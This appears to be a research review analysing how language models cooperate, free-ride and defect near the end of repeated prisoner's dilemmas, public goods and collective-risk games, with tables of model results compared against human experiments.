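The lowest positive risk in the experiment was 10%, so a selfish player who trusts the others should make the last payment at every risk level except zero. At the start of the game, the same player would compare keeping 20 units for certain with keeping an expected 40(1 − p) by contributing nothing, so aiming for the target would be worthwhile only if p were at least 50%. By round 10, the player has spent 18 units that it can't get back, and 2 more will make the rest safe. Cooperation therefore becomes more attractive as the end of this game approaches.

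Trust matters, though. Let q be the chance that all five others pay 2, and suppose the group fails if they don't. Paying then earns an expected 20q + 20(1 − p)(1 − q), which is at least as good as skipping if

q ≥ (1 − p) / (10p).

When the risk is 10%, the player has to be 90% sure that the others won't skip. The player only has to be 10% sure when the risk is 50%, and about 1% sure when it is 90%. Skipping is still the best reply if everyone expects everyone else to skip, so the last round is a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

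If a group is ahead of schedule and the pool holds between 110 and 118 units, any five players can complete it by paying 2 each. One player can therefore skip at the others' expense, but the group may fail if several try this. Once the pool holds 120 units, any further payment is wasted.

### Skipping by the round number or by the pool

The table shows how often each model paid nothing in these situations. It combines all games that used the main prompt, including those played with other models and with programs.

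| Model | Round 10, target already reached | Round 10, any five players can complete it | Round 10, all six must pay | Rounds 7–9, target already reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 13% | 9% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94% | 9% | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 53% | 2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80% | 93% | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen skipped its last payment just as often when the group needed it as when the others could manage without it. When the group had already reached the target by rounds 7 to 9, Qwen almost always kept paying. So its choice to stop followed the round number, not the state of the pool. Huynh and colleagues ran no games with a hidden end, but this comparison provides much of the same evidence, since a model that stopped because further payments were useless would also have stopped in those earlier rounds.

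In self-play, copies of Qwen contributed 2 units in 99% of their moves in rounds 1 to 9, and nothing in 95% of their moves in round 10. Only 2 of their 110 groups reached the target, but all 110 would have if every copy had repeated its round 9 move in round 10.

Qwen probably did not skip because it expected the others to skip, though in self-play that expectation would have been correct. It also skipped when it played with five programs that always paid 2. In 47 of those 50 games, it paid 2 for nine rounds and then nothing, which left the pool 2 units short. Qwen did not know that its partners were programs, but it had seen each of them pay 2 nine times in a row. At a risk of 90%, skipping the last payment replaced a certain 20 units with an expected 2.2.

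In self-play at a risk of 100%, Qwen's groups missed the target in all ten games. This is even harder to explain as selfish calculation, because a group that misses the target is certain to lose everything, so the 2 units a player saves are worthless unless somebody else contributes extra.

A learned rule of defecting in the last round would fit these results better. The collective-risk dilemma resembles the textbook games in which that rule is correct, but following it here usually loses money. The prompt calls the game a "collective-risk social dilemma", which might have triggered the rule, but Qwen still skipped 93% of its last payments when the researchers removed that name and the moral language.

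Other changes in wording had a larger effect. Under two rewordings that kept all the rules, Qwen skipped 57% of its last payments with one and 100% with the other. The first stressed the end more strongly, with the words "exactly 10 rounds, no more and no fewer", so how firmly the prompt announces the end doesn't explain the difference. The skipping rate fell to 41% when the prompt no longer hinted at an equal split. But Qwen then contributed about 35 units per player and every group reached the target, so the last payments hardly mattered.

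Qwen's answers to separate questions about the game also suggest that it was not weighing the payoffs correctly. It gave the correct number of rounds. But when asked which earns more on average, contributing 2 every round and reaching the target or contributing nothing and missing it, Qwen chose contributing nothing in all 90 answers. At a risk of 90%, contributing nothing earns 4 units on average, while contributing 2 every round earns 20.

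### Stopping because the job is done

Claude Haiku 4.5 paid nothing in 46% of its last moves in self-play, but it seems to have done so mostly because the group had already paid enough, not as end-game defection. It skipped 89% of the time when the pool already held 120 units and 12% of the time when it didn't, and its groups reached the target in 108 of 110 games. The prompt did not show the total, so Haiku must have worked out from the record, at least roughly, that the group had paid enough.

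Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was even more reliable when all six players had to pay, but this doesn't show that it compared the payoffs as a selfish player would. In self-play, it paid its usual 2 units every round even at zero risk, when contributing only loses money. After the researchers added to the prompt that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff", its average total contribution at zero risk fell from 20 units to 1.4. With the original prompt, its last payment was probably part of a general habit of paying an equal share until the group reached the target.

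Grok 4.20 had the opposite problem from Qwen and contributed too much. Its groups reached 120 units in round 7 on average, and each copy then contributed another 13 units that brought no benefit.

### Why being ahead hurt GPT-5.6 Luna

GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted most precisely to the size of the pool, but this often made its groups fail. It skipped 2% of the time when the group needed all six payments and 53% of the time when any five players could complete the pool. In self-play, its groups reached the target in 92% of the 99 games where they entered round 10 with exactly 108 units, but in only 27% of the 26 games where they entered with 110 to 118.

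The more a group had saved up, the less likely it was to succeed, because each copy could now hope that the others would pay. With 110 units in the pool, the group can afford only one skipped payment if nobody pays 4. If six copies each skipped independently 53% of the time, the chance of at most one skip would be

0.47⁶ + 6 × 0.53 × 0.47⁵ ≈ 8%.

With 112 units, the group has room for two skips, and the chance rises to about 29%. If each copy skipped only 2% of the time at 108 units, all six would contribute in 0.98⁶ ≈ 89% of games. These rough figures assume that the copies decide independently, and they are close to the observed ones.

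Luna's groups missed the target in 23 of 100 games with a positive risk, although all 23 were on or ahead of schedule after round 9. If every copy had repeated its round-9 move in the last round, the group would have reached the target in about 16 of those games. In the others, at least one copy must have contributed nothing in round 9 as well.

Luna's behaviour is closer to what a selfish player might do than Qwen's is. When five others can finish the job, a player who skips saves 2 units if they do. But copies of one model facing the same pool are likely to reason alike, and the prompt gives them no way to agree on who should skip.

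### One skipped payment in a mixed group

Huynh and colleagues also put different models in the same group and ran ten games at each of three risk levels for every combination. Six copies of Gemini reached the target in all 60 games at those risk levels. When Qwen replaced one copy, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30. The same replacement lowered the success rate of Luna groups from 78% to 30% (9 of 30 games). Five copies of Haiku or Grok still succeeded in all 30 games with Qwen, because they usually paid more than an equal share and could cover the missing payment.

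Qwen nevertheless earned slightly more than the other players in its group. With five copies of Gemini and a risk of 90%, Qwen's expected payoff was 9.5 units and each Gemini's was 9.2. Six copies of Gemini would have earned 20 each. Everyone in a group faces the same catastrophe, so whoever contributes least always earns the most in the group, even when its move has halved its own payoff.

This matters if people choose models by comparing earnings within a group. The researchers simulated a population of six in which higher earners were more likely to be copied, and Qwen spread most. At a risk of 90%, the models this process favoured reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30, with players drawn into different groups, the process favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%. These results depend on which five models were available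 and on a prompt that made Qwen skip nearly every time.

### Free-riding that begins long before the end

A model can also contribute little at the end because it has contributed little throughout the game. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, the copies chose whether to join a group that allowed punishments and rewards or one that did not. Each copy then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members. In the group with sanctions, members could then spend a token to give another member one token or take three away.

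Punishment can weaken the incentive to defect in the last round, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma nobody can respond to the final move. If all seven players are in the group with sanctions, a player who contributes 20 tokens gets back 20 × 1.6 / 7 ≈ 4.6, a net loss of about 15.4. If each of the other six spends one token on punishing a player who gives nothing, that player loses 18. The threat can therefore make contributing worthwhile even in round 15. However, a selfish player would not carry it out, because punishing costs a token and no later rounds remain in which others' better behaviour could repay it.

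OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed an average of only 5.4 tokens. It gave 5 tokens or fewer, which the researchers class as free-riding, in 69% of its decisions. That is an average of 10.4 of the 15 rounds per copy, so the last round could account for at most a tenth of the free-riding. Even if every copy had saved all its free-riding for the end, the average copy would have had to start by round 5, so this can't be mainly a reaction to the end.

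| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Decisions to give 5 or fewer | Choices of the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |

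Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle more with cooperation. The results for the two o1 models support this, but those for o3-mini are less clear. Its average contribution rose with more reasoning, but it free-rode least at the medium reasoning setting and most at the high setting. Comparing one model at several settings is also a better test of the effect of reasoning than comparing o1-mini with Llama, because those two models differ in many other ways.

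Whole-game averages can't rule out an additional drop in the last rounds for any of these models, but they do show that such a drop would explain only a small part of o1-mini's behavior. A gradual fall in contributions would also be ambiguous, as it is when people play public goods games.

### Reputation in a game with a known end

Players in large groups may never meet the same partner twice, so they can't reward or punish each other directly. They can still have a reason to cooperate if others hear what they did. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a donation game. In each round, the program pairs up the players and makes one of each pair the donor. The donor can pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or do nothing. The two then switch roles and move on to new partners.

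In some games, the recipient publishes a message about the donor's choice, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. All players can read these messages before deciding whether to help someone. The prompt describes each model as selfish, far-sighted and rational, and either gives the exact number of rounds or says the game continues indefinitely.

Without messages, a selfish donor has no reason to help in either kind of game, because nobody it meets later will know what it did. With messages and no known end, helping can pay. Suppose the players refuse to help anyone who has been reported for refusing. A donor who keeps a good name pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. If γ is the value of a unit next round relative to a unit now, this is worth

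−c + γb − γ²c + … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²),

which is at least zero when γ ≥ c / b. The standard prompt set γ at 0.99, high enough unless the benefit barely exceeds the cost.

If the end is known, public messages cannot stop cooperation from unraveling through backward induction. A donor in the last round loses c by helping and gains nothing from praise, because no further donations will follow. Selfish donors in that round therefore refuse everyone, including recipients with perfect reputations. This means donors gain nothing by earning a good reputation in the round before, and the same reasoning extends back to round 1. As in the two-player game, doubt about whether everyone is selfish could make helping worthwhile in the early rounds, but not in the last.

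Zhu and colleagues found almost no cooperation in games with a known end and no messages. With messages, the models they class as reasoning models still mostly refused to help, while some chat models helped often. The chat models' help is harder to justify here than in Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, because Zhu and colleagues' prompt explicitly told the models to maximize their own payoff.

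But a high average rate of helping doesn't show that these models helped in the last round. They might have been protecting their reputations until the end, as the theory with doubt allows, or ignoring the end. Helping rates for each round would distinguish these two explanations.

The games without a known end show that most of these models can respond to the value of a reputation. The table gives the share of decisions in which donors helped, averaged over five runs.

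| Model | Without messages | With public messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

The prompt described these games as endless, but the published scores imply that each player was a donor only four times, so the models were reacting to a description of a long future rather than to experience of one.

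Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models are more sensitive to whether cooperation benefits them, rather than less cooperative, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest. DeepSeek-V3.1 offers the cleanest comparison because it played with its reasoning on and off, and in the table it behaves almost identically in both modes. The broader comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models is less clean because it counts Qwen3-235B as a reasoning model. Huynh and colleagues used what appears to be the same version or a closely related one, and they describe it as having no thinking mode.

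## How the models' pattern compares with the human one

With practice, people learn to cooperate for most of a ten-round game and defect in the last few rounds, and then they start defecting a little earlier. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resemble the first part of this pattern, since they often cooperated until round 9 and always defected in round 10. There is little evidence that models also start defecting earlier with practice. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) looked for this shift in five small models and did not find it clearly.

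Few researchers have given people and models the same game. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* did, but its games with a known end lasted at most four rounds, and the published rates are averages over whole games. The human and model figures in this table come from different games, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| First-round cooperation | 80–88% in Embrey and colleagues' easy eight-round game, 49–57% in the difficult one | 100% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 87% for Gemini 3 Pro, 2% for GPT-5 Nano |
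| First defection | Planned for round 7.4 on average in Selten and Stoecker's last supergame | Round 10 for GPT-5, never for the other four models in Pal and colleagues' games |
| Last-round cooperation | 10–37% in a first supergame, usually 12% or less after practice | 0% for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 57% for Claude Opus 4.6, 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Differences between individuals | Large: around 40% of Mao and colleagues' players kept cooperating as long as their partners did | Large between models, probably small between copies of one model |
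| Effect of practice | The first defection moves earlier | No clear trend in Jung and colleagues' models |

It is unclear which human cooperation rate to compare the models with in the last round. A model that starts each match with an empty record has no more practice than a beginner. Compared with beginners, GPT-5 cooperates unusually little in the last round and the Claude models unusually often. But a model, unlike most beginners, has probably read a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma.

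### The claim that models are nicer than people

In 2024, Fontana and colleagues concluded that language models cooperate at least as much as the typical person. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 over 100 rounds against programs that cooperated at random, with a probability the researchers varied. Only Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 fit the study's title, *Nicer Than Humans*. Both were forgiving when the program defected rarely, but Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30% of rounds unless the program always cooperated.

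Fontana and colleagues call Llama 3 exploitative, and in this respect closer to people. A refusal to forgive would explain its play better. A program that cooperates 90% of the time first defects in round 10 on average, so a grim-trigger player, which never cooperates again after a defection, would cooperate with it in only about 10 of the 100 rounds. An exploitative player would also have defected against the program that always cooperated, but Llama 3 cooperated with it almost every time.

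The human side of the comparison is weaker still. Fontana and colleagues took it from earlier experiments in which people played other people, who, unlike a random program, could reward cooperation and punish defection. Their measure of niceness is the share of games in which a player is not the first to defect, which makes it easy to score high against a hostile program. A program that cooperates 10% of the time defects in round 1 of 90% of games, so a player that cooperates once and then always defects would count as nice in at least 90% of games.

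Later results support the claim for some models and contradict it for others. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) cites an experiment by Brookins and DeBacker in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people in earlier research. But Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated in Pal and colleagues' single-round games. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated less than Dal Bó's students did in the same games.

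404 Media covered Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments in an article titled *Gemini is strict and punitive while ChatGPT is catastrophically cooperative, researchers say*. The article describes Gemini as better at switching to defection as the final round approached. That wording is misleading because the matches ended at random, so Gemini couldn't know which round would be the last. It was reacting to having fewer expected rounds left.

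### Whether practice moves the first defection

Jung and colleagues designed an experiment that could show unraveling in models. Five copies of the same model form a group, and in each episode every copy plays one ten-round match against each of the others. The prompt specifies that the game will last "exactly" ten rounds, lists the payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), and instructs the model to maximize its total score. It also includes an anonymous record of earlier episodes, so a copy can learn from experience but can't recognise a former partner.

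The researchers recorded the round in which each player first defected, but they don't report how that round changed across episodes. They write that groups of models often didn't follow the human pattern of cooperating steadily and then defecting. Some players switched back and forth, and others defected early, apparently at random, so the first defection was a poor measure of unraveling. The models' behavior was closer to that of human beginners in Embrey and colleagues' data, who often defected early and then returned to cooperation, than to that of experienced players.

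Even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret. Each copy plays 40 rounds per episode, so the record in its prompt grows quickly, and Liu and colleagues found that some models cooperate less when they see a longer record. There is also some doubt about what the record contained, because Jung and colleagues describe it as total counts of past moves, but the prompt they print lists the moves round by round. Totals would show a copy that others defect but not when they start, and it would need that information to defect one round before them.

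In some groups, the researchers instructed two or all five of the copies to act as "resilient cooperators", modeled on people in Mao and colleagues' study. The instruction includes the words "Avoid end-game defection", so if these copies cooperated to the end, they may just have been following that instruction. The uninstructed copies are more informative, and the next table shows how their play differed between groups with two resilient cooperators and groups with none.

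| Model | Change in cooperation | Change in first defection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14 points | 1.3 rounds later |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +12 points | 0.5 rounds later |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +1 point | Almost none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12 points | None |
| Gemma 3 12B | −9 points | 2.9 rounds earlier |

Jung and colleagues conclude that resilient cooperators improve the play of reasoning models (the first three in the table) but not of the other two. This is weak evidence of a general difference between reasoning models and others, because there are only five models and Olmo's play barely changed. The paper doesn't report how many episodes each group played.

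Even for Qwen and DeepSeek, the improvement may not be the same effect that Mao and colleagues found in people. Half of each uninstructed copy's partners in the mixed groups were resilient cooperators, so a copy that only returned its partners' cooperation would have cooperated more on average. If Qwen also defected later against other uninstructed copies, that would be better evidence that the resilient cooperators had slowed unraveling.

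Gemma's results suggest that its cooperation broke down from the beginning of the game rather than from the end. Its resilient cooperators first defected 6.5 rounds earlier in mixed groups than in groups of only resilient cooperators. The recorded round of first defection can't exceed 11, so their average in mixed groups was no later than round 4.5. Their instructions allowed them to retaliate briefly after a defection, so the uninstructed copies had probably defected even sooner.

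Qwen's written reasoning offers one explanation for early defection. In a separate set of 30-round games, Qwen let p be the chance that its opponent would cooperate and compared the expected points from one round:

cooperate: 3p

defect: 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 4p + 1

Defecting is always better by this calculation, which is correct for the last round. But Qwen used it in round 3, where it leaves out how defecting affects what the opponent does next.

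Jung and colleagues then reminded the models that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total over the game. With this reminder, Qwen cooperated more in the group experiment and first defected later. A player that had reasoned backward from round 10 would already have considered the total, so the reminder should not have changed its play. Qwen seems to have reached the move that backward induction recommends by treating each round as the only one. The reminder hardly changed Llama's play.

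### A hundred rounds with the same or changing partners

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds in an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the players chose between blue and yellow. Some players kept the same partner throughout, while others had changing partners. These are some of the average cooperation rates:

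| | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |

People cooperated about half as often when their partners changed, presumably because a partner they would not meet again could not reciprocate. None of the models reacted this strongly. Falcon 7B stayed above 87% in both conditions, while Llama 3.1 8B and Phi cooperated more with changing partners. With the same partner, Phi cooperated half as often as people did, which is almost identical to the human rate with changing partners. Gao and Raffo nevertheless describe Phi's rate with the same partner as relatively close to the human one.

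The condition with changing partners only loosely followed the human experiment, in which 96 people played one another. Each model instead played a copy of itself that had no memory and was told that its opponent would change. The prompt also included an instruction to act as a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy, which evidently didn't make Qwen less cooperative.

With the same partner, Llama was more cooperative than people for most of the game but ended near the human rate. Qwen still cooperated in every round, and Falcon and Gemma stayed close to full cooperation. The prompt mentioned only "many rounds", so the models did not know that round 100 was the last, and the results are weak evidence about end-game defection. Gao and Raffo don't say whether the people knew which round was the last.

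The plots show ten-round averages, which can hide a sudden change at the end. If everyone cooperated in rounds 91 to 99 and defected in round 100, the last average would still be 90%. Each model appears to have played only one game per condition, so Llama's late decline may not recur.

### Differences between people and differences between copies

An average human rate of last-round cooperation hides differences between players, such as those between Mao and colleagues' resilient cooperators and the people who exploited them.

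A model can match the average human cooperation rate without reproducing the distinct groups of people behind it. Suppose 40% of people always cooperate with a cooperative partner in the last round and the rest always defect. A model that cooperates with 40% probability in that situation would produce the same rate in a large sample. But a person who cooperated in one supergame would almost certainly do so in the next, while a copy of the model would have a 40% chance of doing so again. A researcher who used copies of the model in place of people to study how a stable minority of cooperators affects everyone else would get the wrong answer.

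Different models have different habits. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* compares how often the models in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments returned to cooperation after an opponent had exploited them. Gemini did so about 3% of the time, the OpenAI model between 16% and 47%, depending on the tournament, and Claude about 63%. A researcher could combine several models to create more variety, but there is no reason to expect the mix of models on the market to match the mix of habits in a human population. Even if the researcher changed the proportions until the averages agreed, that would not show that the models respond to the end of the game for human reasons.

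Personas could also add variety, but researchers would have to rule out format effects like the one Ye and colleagues found.

### When people play against machines

People may also treat the end of a game differently when their partner is a machine. Akata and colleagues had 195 people, recruited online, play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4. Participants knew their partner could be a person or an artificial agent, but not which. In one condition, GPT-4 played with its usual prompt. In the other, the researchers asked it to predict the person's move before choosing its own.

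Asking people for a prediction made no detectable difference to their average scores, but mutual cooperation became slightly more common. These findings are compatible. If both players cooperated in 30% of rounds without being asked for a prediction, an effect of the reported size would raise this to about 35% (reading the coefficient as a change in log-odds). Each person gains 3 points when a round changes from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so the average score would rise by only about 0.16 points per round. The experiment was too small to detect such a small increase.

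GPT-4 would have been a good opponent for studying how people play the last round. If it played people as it had played other models, people's best plan was to defect only in the last round, though this would have raised their bonus by just 2 cents. The main article gives averages over all ten rounds, and the analysis of play over time is in a supplement. People never played each other in the experiment, so it can't show whether they cooperated less because they suspected they were playing a machine.

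In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people chatted with GPT-5.2 and played indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas against it. The paper compares them with 108 people who had played in human pairs in an earlier experiment. Cooperation with the model was high, and at first similar to cooperation between people. But these games had no known last round, and the chat may have encouraged cooperation, so people might still be quicker to defect against a model than against a person when the end is near.

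A Spanish experiment published in 2026 found a clearer difference. Its 346 students played ten-round games and cooperated less with computer programs than with people. The programs were not language models, so the result may not apply to a partner that can chat or explain itself. It also may not apply in every country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues found that people in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans in two economic games, while people in Japan treated both alike.

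These differences matter for experiments that pair people with models. A person who defects in round 10 may be responding to the end, or may have been more willing all along to exploit a machine. To separate the two explanations, researchers can tell participants that they are playing a person in one condition and a model in another, with opponents that play identically in both, and repeat both conditions without revealing when the game will end.

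### Using models in place of human subjects

Some researchers use models instead of people in behavioural experiments because models are cheaper and easier to recruit. Teo argues that this doesn't work in strategic games. Teo suggests that a person's choice is the one classical game theory prescribes plus a correction, δ (unrelated to the continuation probability), which reflects people's limited ability to compute. For well-known games, a model can retrieve the textbook solution without computing it, so its δ should be close to zero.

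The evidence from repeated prisoner's dilemmas fits this account poorly. If the classical solution to a ten-round game is to defect in every round, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were as far from it as possible when they cooperated in all ten. In the single-round comparison that Teo cites, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%, so GPT-3.5 was further from the classical rate of zero. Teo allows other theoretical baselines when defection in every round is an implausible prediction of behaviour. One of these might fit the data better, but the hypothesis is hard to test unless researchers choose the baseline before they see the results.

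Teo's conclusion can still be right even if the explanation is wrong. A substitute for people in a study of end-game behaviour has to respond similarly when the experimenter changes the game, even if its overall rate of cooperation differs. The models have done badly on this. Unlike Dal Bó's students, the models in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* did not become noticeably more cooperative when the continuation probability rose from 0.5 to 0.75, and Gao and Raffo's models did not react to changing partners as people did. Practice drives much of the human pattern, but its effect on models remains unproven.

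The case against newer models is less complete. Jung and colleagues and Gao and Raffo used small models, and nobody appears to have tested GPT-5 or a recent Claude model on 25 ten-round supergames with its earlier games in the prompt. Training on human data could also make models play more like people. Kolluri and colleagues, cited by Teo, trained a model on responses from past social-science experiments and brought its answers 36% closer to the distribution of human answers. But that figure covers a wide range of questions, and the improvement may not carry over to a long sequence of moves against a partner who reacts.

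For a demanding test, researchers could train or prompt a model with data from three of the four treatments in Embrey and colleagues' experiment, then have it predict cooperation in the fourth, in every round of every supergame. The model would have to predict both how often people cooperate in the final round and how the round of their first defection changes with practice. Until a model passes a test like this, researchers can use it to find confusing instructions or software errors before an experiment, but they still need human participants to measure how people behave near the end.
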